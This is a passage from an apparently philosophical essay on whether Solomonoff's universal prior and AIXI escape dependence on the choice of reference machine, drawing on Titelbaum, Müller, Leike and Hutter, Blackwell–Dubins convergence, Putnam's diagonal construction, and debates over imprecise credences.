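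The emeralds show how such a proof works. Assume that every emerald is green or blue, and take "green" and "grue" as the basic predicates. "Observed" then means "both green and grue, or neither", so swapping the two words doesn't change its meaning. The swap turns "all observed emeralds are green" into "all observed emeralds are grue", which is the same fact. But it turns "the next emerald, still unobserved, is green" into "the next emerald, still unobserved, is grue", which is a different prediction. If only form matters, the evidence can't favour one prediction over the other. Titelbaum constructs a suitable language for any evidence and any two hypotheses that have no special logical connections. His languages have only finitely many basic sentences, so the result, unlike the cube puzzle, doesn't depend on infinite ranges.

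Any substantive account of evidence must therefore treat some properties as special before the evidence comes in. In Solomonoff's theory, the choice of universal machine determines which ones. David Lewis held that some properties, such as being green, are more natural than others. Titelbaum replies that an agent would have to work out from its evidence which properties are natural, and that it couldn't do this without already knowing what its evidence favours.

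Someone could avoid this circle by claiming that agents can know a priori which properties are special. Titelbaum considers that option but suggests that favouring is instead relative to features of the agent. If so, Ann and Ben might each have their own machine. Titelbaum's theorem shows that logical form alone can't determine the right prior. It doesn't rule out a further principle about which properties matter, or show that an agent's credences should be imprecise.

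### A universal machine that expects a change

The probability of a one under the flipped machine depends on the probability of a zero under the original. Another construction makes the agent almost certain that a pattern will break at whatever point we choose.

The new machine depends on a whole number n, which can be as large as we like. It checks whether its program starts with ten zeros. If it does, the machine runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest of the program. Otherwise, it ignores the rest of the program and prints n zeros followed by ones forever.

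This machine is universal, because putting ten zeros in front of any program for the ordinary machine makes the new machine print the same thing. But a random program starts with ten zeros only once in 1,024 times. Let P be the ordinary machine's prior and Q the new machine's, and write 0ⁿ for a string of n zeros. Then:

Q(0ⁿ1) = (1 − 2^(−10)) + 2^(−10) × P(0ⁿ1)

Q(0ⁿ) = (1 − 2^(−10)) + 2^(−10) × P(0ⁿ)

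After n zeros, the probability of a one is Q(0ⁿ1)/Q(0ⁿ). The numerator is at least 1 − 2^(−10) and the denominator is at most 1, so the probability is at least 1 − 2^(−10), or about 0.999.

If n is a million, the agent can see a million zeros and still be 99.9% sure that the next bit is a one, because the machine needs only the one-bit program "1" to print n zeros followed by a one. Smithson's hypothesis that a stable chance is about to fall to zero looked needlessly complicated, but on a machine like this a sudden change is as simple as any pattern can be. The invariance theorem still holds, with a ten-bit compiler in one direction and a compiler that specifies n in the other.

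Even if nobody would pick this machine without already knowing n, an agent that chooses its machine before seeing any data still needs a reason to choose one machine over another.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, state the principle behind such examples as a lemma about mixtures. A universal mixture is a weighted sum of all the semimeasures that some program can approximate from below, each with a positive weight. Take a universal mixture ξ and any one of these semimeasures, ρ. For rational numbers q and q′, with q positive, q′ at least zero and a sum of at most 1, the lemma implies that

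q × ξ + q′ × ρ

is also a universal mixture. The proof takes one line: multiply all the old weights by q and add q′ to the weight of ρ, and every weight is still positive. Leike and Hutter state the lemma for environments that respond to an agent's actions, but the same proof works for plain sequences. In the example, q is 2^(−10), q′ is 1 − 2^(−10), and ρ gives all its probability to n zeros followed by ones.

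The lemma concerns mixtures, so applying it to machines requires that each mixture be the Solomonoff prior of some machine. Mathematicians already knew that the two kinds of prior agree up to constant factors, but constant factors can reverse a prediction. Wood and colleagues prove that the two classes of prior are identical, apart from the value given to the empty string. To turn a mixture into a machine, they give each component a set of code words whose total probability equals its weight.

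It follows that for any computable prior and any fixed amount of data to which it gives positive probability, some universal machine yields almost the same predictions. In the coin example, after three heads, Ann gives a fourth head a probability of 17/18, and Ben gives it 5/8. One universal machine yields predictions as close as we like to Ann's, and another does the same for Ben's. Requiring them to use a universal prior would therefore hardly change what either of them expects from the next toss.

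Under certain conditions, universal priors converge as data accumulate, but no fixed amount of data is enough for all of them, because n can be any number. Leike and Hutter also use the lemma to construct "dogmatic" priors, which can stop AIXI from trying the actions that would correct its beliefs. Hutter had claimed that AIXI has no adjustable parameters, but twelve years later he and Leike called it "a relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine.

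### Müller's random walk

Most people would call the ten-zeros machine unnatural, and a theory of natural machines might exclude it. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists formally identifying natural machines as the most important open problem in the field and probably the hardest. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to derive naturalness from how easily computers emulate each other.

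He starts with a simple universal computer, which he calls "nice", and a string of a million random bits. His "bad" computer prints this string when its program is 0. If the program starts with 1, it runs the nice computer on the rest. The string has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on the nice computer and more than 1/2 on the bad one, although both are universal. But the bad computer needs only one extra bit to imitate the nice one, while the nice computer needs about a million to imitate the bad one, because the imitating program has to include the string. Perhaps unnatural computers are generally hard to imitate.

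Müller applies this idea to all universal computers at once by imagining a random walk. After a universal computer reads one random bit, it behaves like a new computer that has yet to receive any input, and at least one of the two possible bits leads to a computer that is still universal. The walk moves only between universal computers, and chooses with equal probability if both bits lead to one. If, in the long run, the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each computer regardless of where it started, these shares would form a stationary distribution and could serve as measures of naturalness. Averaging the computers' priors with the shares as weights would then give a prior that depends on no particular machine.

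Müller proves that no such distribution exists. He constructs an endless series of universal computers, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the next k bits are all zeros, computer k turns into a fixed ordinary computer. Otherwise it turns into computer k + 1, which happens with a probability of 1 − 2^(−k). Starting from computer 1, the probability that the walk follows the series for ever is therefore at least

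1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …

which is about 0.29. Since the walk can wander off and never return, its long-run share of time at each computer is zero, and the shares can't add up to 1.

We can also prove this from symmetry. If we relabel the outputs of all computers by the same computable one-to-one rule, as when we flipped the later bits, the computers imitate each other exactly as easily as before. A distribution based only on imitation would therefore have to give every string the same probability, which is impossible because there are infinitely many strings.

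A stationary distribution exists for some restricted sets of computers. In Müller's example, every computer in the set resets to the same universal computer whenever a certain word appears in its input. The resets keep the walk returning to that computer, but someone has to choose the word and the computer. Relabelling the outputs of a whole set also produces another set with an equally good stationary distribution.

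Müller concludes that any attempt to remove machine dependence will leave at least the ambiguity of how to label the outputs. His argument relies on a physical interpretation in which relabelling strings amounts to renaming the objects they describe. The argument is convincing against methods that look only at relations between computers. Someone could still resist it if they had an independent reason to prefer one labelling, but that would require the kind of a priori knowledge of special properties that Titelbaum doubts we have.

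### Other ways to choose a machine

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests that a machine is natural if an agreed reference machine has a short compiler for it. This test excludes Müller's bad computer, whose compiler would need a million bits. It is less effective against the ten-zeros machine, because the compiler can specify n briefly if n is a round number like a million. The test works against built-in preferences for complex strings, but n zeros followed by ones is a simple string on ordinary machines too.

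We could also require a short compiler in the other direction, but the ten-zeros machine needs only ten bits to imitate the ordinary one. In either case, someone has to decide how short the compiler must be. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that such requirements only shift the choice to the reference machine. If we flip the later outputs of the reference machine and all its neighbours, the compilers between them stay the same length, so we can't use those lengths to determine which group is the natural one.

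*Very small machines.* Another option is to use the smallest universal machine. Checking for ten zeros takes extra rules, so the agent would have a reason to reject the ten-zeros machine. But a machine's size might mean its number of internal states, the number of symbols it can write or the number of rules in its table. Designers can often save states by adding symbols, so we would need to know how many symbols are worth one state, just as we needed a rate of exchange between particles and forces. Turing machines are also only one model of computation, and different machines would be small in models with other basic operations. Finally, preferring small machines already applies Occam's razor, which we were supposed to use the machine to define.

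Özkural's *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine. It measures the complexity of a message by the volume of the smallest physical device that could emit it, and gives a device of volume V a weight proportional to e^(−λV), where λ determines how quickly the weight falls as the volume grows. If λ is 1, each extra unit of volume reduces the weight by 63%, and if λ is 0.1, by just under 10%. Özkural calls 1 the unbiased choice, but adds that a smaller number may be preferable for physical reasons. The effect of setting λ to 1 also depends on the unit of volume, for which he favours Planck units, which are based on constants of nature. He offers six more measures, based on energy or on action (energy multiplied by time), and different measures can give different priors.

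The ideal agent faces a further difficulty, because how small a device can be depends on the laws of physics, and the agent needs its prior to weigh different laws against each other. If it measures complexity by the laws of our universe, its prior already relies on the evidence for those laws. Özkural reports that Solomonoff found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information, which he thought any useful prior needed.

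An agent that can't decide between machines might average their priors. To average two priors equally, we can build a machine that imitates one of the two machines or the other, depending on the first bit of its program. Its Solomonoff prior is exactly the average of theirs, so the agent has still chosen a single machine. By the theorem of Wood and colleagues, an average over infinitely many machines is also the Solomonoff prior of a single machine, provided that a program can list the machines and approximate their weights from below. The weights can't all be equal, because the list is infinite. We could give more weight to machines with shorter descriptions, but we would need to choose a language for the descriptions.

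## Whether evidence removes the dependence on the prior

A defender of Solomonoff's prior can admit that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary but deny that it matters. After three heads, Ann and Ben had credences of 8/9 and 1/4 that the coin was double-headed. After ten heads their credences are 99.9% and 97.7%, and after twenty both are above 99.99%. If every admissible prior eventually gives the same answers, it hardly matters that no principle picks one out. This reply would make premise 3 of Clifton's argument harmless without refuting it. Mathematicians have proved a good deal in favour of the reply for pure prediction.

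### The merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem in 1962. Let p and q be two probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations, and suppose that every event with a positive probability under p also has one under q. (Mathematicians then call p "absolutely continuous" with respect to q.) Two agents start with p and q, see the same observations and update by Bayes' rule. After n observations, let dₙ be their largest disagreement about any event A:

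dₙ = sup |p(A | first n observations) − q(A | first n observations)|

The theorem states that dₙ tends to 0 with probability 1 according to p. Since dₙ measures disagreement about the whole future as well as the next observation, the agents also come to agree on, for example, whether the sequence will contain infinitely many ones.

Universal priors satisfy the condition because, by the invariance theorem, each of them gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that another gives it. The same fraction also applies to all events about infinite sequences, so an event with positive probability under one universal prior has positive probability under every other.

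The theorem still applies if we treat the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends. Each universal prior is then an ordinary distribution over finite and infinite sequences, and every machine gives every possible ending some probability. Neth normalises the priors instead. This needs more care, because the fixed fraction isn't guaranteed to hold once we divide by a different total at each step on each machine.

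"Almost surely" means that agreement can fail only on a set of sequences to which p gives a probability of zero. An event with zero probability can still be possible, as with a fair coin landing heads for ever. So the theorem establishes that each agent is certain, according to its own prior, that the other will come to agree with it. The philosopher Gordon Belot has criticised this certainty as immodest.

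Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that for any pair of universal priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. No program can print such a sequence, because on a computable sequence the predictions of every universal prior converge to the correct next bits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the more general result that a universal mixture eventually predicts accurately if a computable random process generates the data. An agent that is sure its world is computable can therefore disregard such sequences.

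### A limit on the number of errors

The merging theorem doesn't indicate how long agreement will take. Solomonoff's bound is more informative. Suppose that at each step the agent loses −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that came up. It loses 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, and 10 bits if it was 1/1,024. Because the probabilities multiply, the losses add up to −log₂ P(x), where x is everything seen so far.

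If a program of ℓ bits prints the whole sequence, then P(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ) however long x becomes, so the total loss never exceeds ℓ. The agent loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can make at most ℓ such errors in total. Since ℓ can be the length of the shortest program, Leike and Hutter say that the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence bounds the number of errors, up to a constant multiple.

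Sterkenburg proves a version that doesn't require the sequence to be computable. On every sequence, not just almost surely, an agent that uses a mixture loses at most −log₂ w more than any given predictor in it, where w is that predictor's starting weight.

Solomonoff proved a similar result for random processes in 1978. Suppose the true process has a weight of 2^(−k) in the agent's mixture. At each step, the agent's error is the difference between its probability of a one and the true probability. The expected sum of the squared errors over the infinite future is at most k × (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35k. If k is 100, the expected number of errors of 0.1 or more is fewer than 3,500.

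These bounds hold even for the ten-zeros machine, which leaves the agent 99.9% sure of a one after n zeros. If the sequence is all zeros and the ordinary machine has a 3-bit program for it, the ten-zeros machine has a 13-bit program, so the agent can lose at most 13 bits. It loses almost nothing on the first n zeros and about 10 bits on the next zero. That zero eliminates every program that doesn't start with ten zeros, and from then on the agent's predictions are exactly those of the ordinary machine.

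### Choosing the machine before the data

The correction comes only after n zeros, however, and n can be any number. Two statements about the endless zeros are both true:

- For every universal machine, there is an amount of data after which the agent is nearly sure of another zero.
- For every amount of data, there is a universal machine on which the agent is nearly sure of a one.

The same is true of the coin. Twenty heads bring Ann's and Ben's credences close together, but someone who started with a credence of one in a billion that the coin was double-headed would still give it only about 0.1%. For any number of heads, there is a prior low enough to leave someone unconvinced.

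Sterkenburg makes the same distinction about complexity. For two fixed machines, a sequence's complexity per bit on one approaches its complexity per bit on the other as the sequence grows. But for a fixed sequence, we can find two machines on which its complexities differ by any amount, and the ratio between the probabilities they assign it can be arbitrarily large. Solomonoff's bound is compatible with this. Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that the bounds on a particular sequence are finite but can be arbitrarily large.

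Someone might object that the dissenting machine is a cheat, because we first see a million zeros and then build a machine that predicts a one. Scientists distrust hypotheses tailored to known results, and the objector would say that the agent should likewise have to choose its language before the data arrive.

This is a good rule, and an agent that follows it gets the full benefit of Solomonoff's bound. The rule stops an agent from changing machines later, but gives no reason to start with one machine instead of another. An agent could choose the machine with n equal to a million before the first observation, just as it could choose the ordinary machine. If two agents start with these different machines and then see a million zeros, both have obeyed the rule, but they disagree almost completely about the next bit.

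The rule would be enough if there were only finitely many candidate machines, because on any computable sequence their predictions would all nearly agree after some point. No single point works for the whole class of universal machines, so the defender still needs a principle that narrows the class.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests settling on a reference machine that is a "Schelling point", an option people can expect each other to choose because it stands out. People could then keep their preferred programming languages and supply interpreters for them. The exact choice of machine would matter little, provided it gives the basic constructions short descriptions. This is sensible for researchers who want to compare results, but the benefit of coordinating is a pragmatic reason, which premise 3 sets aside. An agent deciding what to believe before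 any evidence also has nobody to coordinate with.

Researchers in the field usually respond by proving only theorems that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this practice and adopts it for a physical theory, counting as predictions only what doesn't depend on the machine. One machine-independent result is that after n ones in a row, the probability of another approaches 1 as n grows, but no such result gives that probability for n = 100. Accepting only what holds under all the priors is coherent, but an agent with a set of priors forms its beliefs the same way, so this policy offers little support for having a single prior.

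The agent might instead learn which machine to use from the data. In Young's hierarchical version of Solomonoff induction, the agent starts with weights on all the universal machines, called a hyperprior, and learns from a collection of sequences. Each sequence shifts weight towards the machines that made it probable. If the source of the data has a weight of 2^(−50), the agent loses at most 50 bits more on the whole collection than if it had known the source. For a collection of 1,000 sequences, the extra loss averages at most 0.05 bits per sequence.

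A weighted average of the Solomonoff priors of all universal machines is still the Solomonoff prior of a single machine, and Young proves the converse, that any single machine's prior can be written as such an average. Allowing for uncertainty about the machine therefore leaves the set of possible priors unchanged, and Young accepts that the choice of hyperprior over machines matters in the same way as the choice of machine did. He concludes that, in the search for natural machines, a natural class of priors can't allow arbitrary weights on all universal machines.

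### Neth's dilemma

The convergence results concern universal priors, which no computer can calculate. Defenders usually answer that a computer can approximate them, for example by running each program for a limited time. Neth argues that this answer undermines the appeal to convergence, because computable approximations don't have to converge.

His argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 to criticize Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal inductive logic. For any prior p that a computer can calculate, the construction produces a binary sequence D that p predicts badly. D starts with a zero. Each later bit depends on the probability that p gives to a one, given the sequence so far. If that probability is below 1/2, the next bit is a one, and otherwise it is a zero.

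A program can print D, because a program can calculate p. After the first bit, p never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−(n−1)) and the whole sequence a probability of zero. An agent that starts with p will never do better than guessing on D, although D follows a fixed rule.

The sequence D can be very simple. After seeing k ones in n bits, an agent with Huemer's even spread over chances assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being a one. D starts with a zero, which lowers that probability from 1/2 to 1/3, so the next bit is a one. That brings the probability back to 1/2, so the next bit is a zero. D continues as 010101…, and the agent never learns this pattern, though a child would recognise it.

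Another computable prior may give that same sequence a positive probability, and then the condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem fails. According to Neth, Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed in 2018 that if a prior p gives a positive probability to some event that has zero probability under another prior q, then p also gives a positive probability to polarisation, in which the largest disagreement between p and q tends to 1 as both are updated on the same evidence.

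Suppose Dan is certain that the coin is fair, while Ann still thinks it equally likely to be fair or double-headed. If every toss lands heads, Ann becomes almost certain that all future tosses will too, but Dan's probability for this stays at zero. Ann initially assigns probability 1/2 to this permanent and nearly total disagreement, while Dan is certain that they will end up agreeing.

So two people who use different computable approximations may disagree forever. Neth considers requiring all acceptable approximations to give zero probability to the same events. They would then converge, but they would all rule out some computable sequences in advance, whereas Solomonoff's prior was attractive because it could learn any computable pattern. Sterkenburg adds that "approximation" is a weak requirement, because any computable prediction method approximates the universal prior of some machine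 under some limits on computing.

One might reply that an agent could hold a universal prior and use the approximation only to calculate what it believes. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it could never compute. An ideal agent can, because it computes any probability at once. It can accept that the prior is incomputable and keep the convergence results, so Neth's form of the dilemma affects people and machines but not the ideal agent.

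Putnam's construction still applies to the ideal agent, because it works for any prior, computable or not, if we no longer require a program to print the diagonal sequence D. The normalised universal prior therefore has its own diagonal sequence, which an ideal agent could produce but no ordinary computer could. A second ideal agent might give that sequence half its prior probability and distribute the other half as the first agent's prior does. If the sequence occurs, the second agent becomes almost certain of each next bit, while the first never gives it a probability above 1/2.

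To exclude such cases, both agents would have to agree in advance that the world is computable. Sterkenburg calls this a very general assumption but still an inductive one, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as Schervish knows, nature is not subject to the same computing restrictions as statisticians. Admitting a wider class of hypotheses does not remove the problem, because Sterkenburg shows that the diagonal argument applies again at every level of the standard hierarchy of incomputable functions. Ideal agents are certain to converge only if they already agree on what has probability zero, and because they have unlimited computing power, they lack the most obvious reason to agree that the world is computable.

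### When the agent's actions determine its evidence

So far, both agents have watched the same sequence. An agent that acts affects what it sees, so two agents with different priors may act differently and receive different evidence. The standard model of this situation is AIXI, Hutter's extension of Solomonoff induction from prediction to action.

In each cycle of interaction with its environment, AIXI chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment here is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened. AIXI's prior is a universal mixture of such environments. AIXI discounts later rewards so that their sum is finite, rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

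Leike and Hutter explain that as AIXI gathers evidence, its estimate of the value of its own policy (the rule that selects an action after each history) converges to the true value. But AIXI may never learn what would have happened had it acted differently. They use this limitation to prove that a universal prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

Suppose AIXI has two buttons. The left button always gives a reward of 0.1 and the right button always gives 0.9. We want a universal prior that makes AIXI press the left button forever. We start with any universal mixture, called ξ, and define a "hell" environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts as long as the agent presses left. If the agent ever presses right, every later reward is zero. We then give hell a weight of 0.5 and ξ a weight of 0.005. The result is another universal mixture, by the mixing lemma.

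While the agent presses left, hell and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so no observation can change their relative weights. Hell remains 100 times as likely as ξ, so its probability stays at 100/101, or about 99%. Pressing right gives a reward of zero in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. The expected reward from pressing left is whatever ξ predicts. As long as that is more than 0.01, the agent presses left and never discovers that the right button gives a reward of 0.9.

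This is one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors. Their proof works for any computable policy and any positive threshold ε in place of 0.01, with weights of 1/2 for hell and ε/2 for ξ. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this kind of prior will keep to the policy, although random guessing would do better. An agent that cares only about its next reward is the exception, because a threat of later punishment has no effect on it.

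This doesn't contradict Solomonoff's bound. The agent makes few errors in predicting the results of the actions it takes. It is mistaken about an action that its prior keeps it from ever taking.

The result is stronger if the agent cares about only a fixed number of steps. An agent following a given policy can then go through only finitely many histories, so we can set ε below the lowest value that ξ gives the policy in any of them. So for every policy, some universal prior makes that policy's action the only optimal one at every point the agent can reach by following it. No behaviour over a finite lifetime could therefore show that an agent had broken the rule "maximise expected reward under some universal prior".

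Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", under which every policy is optimal for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine matches the first m bits of its program to the agent's m actions, and where the bit is a one, it switches the action before passing it to the environment. Those bits are random, so the environment receives a random series of actions whatever the agent does, and every policy has the same expected rewards.

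### Optimality doesn't single out a prior

Pareto optimality cannot rule out bad priors by the behaviour they produce. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in all environments and better in some. Hutter had proved that AIXI has this property for every universal prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has it when the class of environments includes all computable ones. For any policy and a rival, some computable environment leads up to the point where they first choose different actions, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 if it takes the rival's. So no rival can do at least as well in every environment.

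A stricter standard is a policy's average value over all environments. Legg and Hutter proposed such an average, weighted by a universal prior, as a measure of intelligence. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same universal machine as AIXI does. If the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also a universal prior under which that policy gets almost the highest possible score. We therefore can't use the measure to choose a prior without first choosing one to weight the environments.

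### Exploration, traps and unnatural machines

One response to the dogmatic prior is to make the agent explore. With Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current credences, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, then draws again. An agent with the dogmatic prior would draw from ξ about once in every 101 draws, and some of those draws would lead it to try the right button. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its value approaches that of the best policy. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, its average shortfall in reward per step also tends to zero.

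But the agent with two buttons judged that pressing right was worth at most 0.0099, less than pressing left. If it tries the right button anyway, it is no longer maximising expected utility under its prior. This may be wise, but its choice then depends on something other than the prior.

Asymptotic optimality is also a weak guarantee. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can achieve it by falling into a trap. If an agent takes an action that leaves it with no reward for ever, it counts as optimal from then on, because no agent could do better from there. They also note that BayesExp, an earlier agent with added exploration, has to take actions that, by its own estimate, will very likely lose it a great deal of reward.

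Another response is to consider only environments without traps. In some of these, the agent can always get from any state to any other, and the next observation depends only on the current state and action. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes, the policy that maximises expected reward becomes optimal in the long run, so dogmatic priors do no lasting harm. But the agent would have to believe it was in such an environment before seeing any evidence, and that is a substantial belief about the world. It is also false for people, since death is irreversible.

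The remaining reply is that nobody would choose such strange machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind both constructions should count as unnatural, and they calculate the lengths of the compilers. The indifference prior looks suspicious by this measure, because its machine needs up to m extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, which is a lot if the agent lives long. The dogmatic prior's machine needs only −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the compiler has to describe the policy, the threshold and the ordinary machine, but a policy like "always press left" has a very short description. So a limit on compiler length could exclude dogmatic priors for complicated policies and still admit them for simple ones.

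Hutter has since moved partway towards using a set of distributions, though for a different reason. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to goals other than reward, which requires an interpretation of the missing probability. Many researchers interpret it as a chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance, and to replace the universal mixture with the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least as much probability as the mixture does.

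In the earlier example, where a zero had a probability of 8/11 and a one had 2/11, the remaining 1/11 could go to either, so the probability of a zero would range from 8/11 to 9/11. Wyeth and Hutter study a rule that gives the missing probability to the worst continuation, and show that the usual formula for AIXI's expected reward is a special case of this rule. But their set contains only the distributions that one machine's missing probability leaves open, and an agent that started with a different machine would have a different set.

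## From several admissible priors to a set of priors

If premise 3 of Clifton's argument is true, several priors violate no principle the ideal agent accepts. The conclusion that the agent's credences should be imprecise also requires premise 4, that the agent must not add distinctions its principles don't support.

*Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) gives an example that provides a reason to doubt premise 4. Suppose I promise to pay you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers to your lecture, and you arrive in trousers that are a borderline case of neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether I owe you the money, but that doesn't oblige me to pay you in some indeterminate way, perhaps by hiding £100 somewhere near you. Similarly, the principles of rationality might require a precise prior without settling which one.

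The agent could keep one admissible prior, average them all, or remain unsure which is right. It could also treat the choice of prior as a matter of values, or hold the whole set of admissible priors.

### Keeping one of the admissible priors

Permissivists let the agent adopt any admissible prior and carry on as an ordinary Bayesian. This preserves all of standard decision theory, and people already make similar choices when they act, as when a hungry person offered two identical meals just takes one. But taking a meal doesn't require believing that it is better, whereas adopting a prior requires Ann to believe that the coin is as likely to be double-headed as fair, and to rely on this in every later decision about it.

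If nothing favours Ann's prior of 1/2 over Ben's 1/25, we might also wonder what stops her from switching to his whenever she likes. Measures of accuracy provide an answer. The Brier score, for example, gives a credence q a penalty of (1 − q)² if the proposition is true and q² if it is false. An agent with credence p therefore expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q equals p. Ann expects a penalty of 0.25 from her own credence and about 0.46 from Ben's. Ben expects about 0.04 from his own and 0.25 from Ann's. Each of them has a reason not to switch.

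However, an agent with any other precise credence would have the same kind of reason to keep it, so an agent can't use the score to choose a starting credence. Ann can defend her credence of 1/2 only with a calculation that already uses it. That is a problem for Clifton, who wants a reason for every belief, but not for a permissivist, who asks only that a belief break no rule.

### Averaging them

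An average takes every admissible prior into account. It may also use more information than the set alone if the agent finds some of the priors more reasonable than others.

DiGiovanni replies that the weights are as undetermined as the priors. Each distribution in the set represents one way of weighing the considerations, and the agent has no grounds for saying which is best. If it can't say whether a fundamental force adds as much complexity as seven kinds of particle or eight, it can hardly say that the first rate deserves exactly 30% of the weight. If its principles did entail the weights, the weighted average would be the one right prior, so premise 3 would be false.

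Equal weights look less arbitrary, but DiGiovanni points out that different ways of weighing evidence aren't symmetrical like the sides of a coin, and that the result depends on what we average. Suppose a plan works only if two steps both succeed. Every admissible prior treats the steps as independent and gives each the same probability, a, which ranges from 0.4 to 1 across the priors. The probability that the plan works is a², which ranges from 0.16 to 1.

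- If we average the inputs, we take the midpoint of the range for a, which is 0.7. The plan then has a probability of 0.49.
- If we average the outputs, we take the midpoint of the range for a², which is 0.58.

Someone who will go ahead only if the plan is more likely to work than fail would give up after the first calculation and go ahead after the second. The problem remains even if we average all the distributions instead of selecting the one with a equal to 0.7, as the first method does. Spreading the weight evenly over the values of a gives the plan a probability of 0.52, while spreading it evenly over the values of a² gives 0.58. This is the same problem as the cube factory, with a in place of the side length and a² in place of the area of a face.

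The agent might instead rely on its best guess, the number it would presumably give if forced to name one. DiGiovanni accepts that this number may be better than the other precise numbers, but denies that it must be better than having no precise number. Giving a number when forced is a decision, and the number doesn't have to express a belief. The agent can also treat its inclination to say 0.55 as evidence and update every distribution in its set accordingly. This may narrow the range without reducing it to a single number.

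Hunches can carry information. Skilled forecasters give precise probabilities for geopolitical events and do better than chance. But they have evidence about the world and a record of past forecasts, and DiGiovanni questions how far their success extends to unfamiliar subjects. An ideal agent choosing a prior before seeing any evidence has no such record.

### Being unsure which credences are right

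Carr wants to keep precise credences without overstating how clear the evidence is. In an example she takes from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The evidence doesn't seem to support a credence of 0.44 that the next object will be toothpaste any better than it supports 0.21 or 0.78.

Defenders of imprecision conclude that your credence should be a set of numbers. Carr thinks you can instead have a precise credence about the toothpaste and be uncertain which credence your evidence supports. You may even doubt that your own credence is the rational one. For example, someone might have good evidence that they tend to be overconfident on a subject, and equally good evidence that they tend to be underconfident. They may have no reason to adjust their credences in either direction, but they should doubt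 that those credences are exactly right.

She argues that an agent with a precise credence isn't thereby claiming to know more than they do, because their ignorance is reflected in how easily the credence changes. Suppose a factory makes coins with every possible bias, and you have no idea which kind you hold. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible biases, your credence in heads is 1/2, as it would be for a coin you knew was fair. But after three heads in a row, your credence in a fourth rises to 4/5, whereas for the fair coin it stays at 1/2.

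The philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of imprecise credences, objects that this even spread still commits you to strangely specific opinions. It gives fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses a probability of 17/101, which is exactly 1/606 higher than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether you know enough to say that it would be a mistake to bet $100 on the die instead. Carr answers that you don't, since you can be uncertain whether your evidence supports 17/101, and therefore whether betting on the die would be a mistake.

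But you still have to bet. On what Carr calls the most conservative view, you should choose by your credence about the tosses, not by your credence about which credences are rational. You would therefore bet on the tosses regardless of your doubts. Joyce could reasonably say that he was objecting to this preference.

Carr's argument is more damaging to people who defend sets but give some distributions more weight than others. If the weights measure how well each distribution fits the evidence, she says, they are just the agent's credences about what the evidence supports, and the set is a complicated description of a precise state of mind. Someone who does not weight the distributions avoids this argument, though Carr thinks an unweighted set is as arbitrary as a single prior.

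Carr's view is harder to apply to an ideal agent if premise 3 is true. The agent would know the right prior if its principles entailed one, and if they entail none, there is no fact for it to be uncertain about. Carr replies that even an ideally rational agent might not know everything rationality requires. She also suggests that it might be reasonable to be uncertain about something indeterminate, such as whether a hummingbird is blue or green, but she leaves this open.

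Even then, the agent needs a precise prior, and Carr deliberately doesn't say which one. She mentions a principle that an agent's credence should be the average of the credences that might be rational, weighted by how likely each is to be the rational one, but an agent that followed it would again have to find the weights.

### Treating the prior as a measure of care

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, has suggested another interpretation of the prior, for someone who thinks that all possible worlds exist. If every world is real, p(w) can measure how much the agent cares about what happens in world w, instead of how likely w is to be the real one.

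The agent still chooses the act with the highest value of

Σ p(w) × u(w)

where u(w) is the value of the act's result in world w. The formula gives the same answer whether p(w) measures likelihood or care. It even reproduces Bayes' rule. Suppose Ann cares equally about the worlds where the coin is double-headed and those where it is fair. Once she has seen three heads, her bet affects only the worlds where someone in her position has seen the same. These include all the double-headed worlds, with a weight of 1/2, and an eighth of the fair ones, with a weight of 1/16. The ratio is 8 to 1, so she bets exactly as she did with a credence of 8/9.

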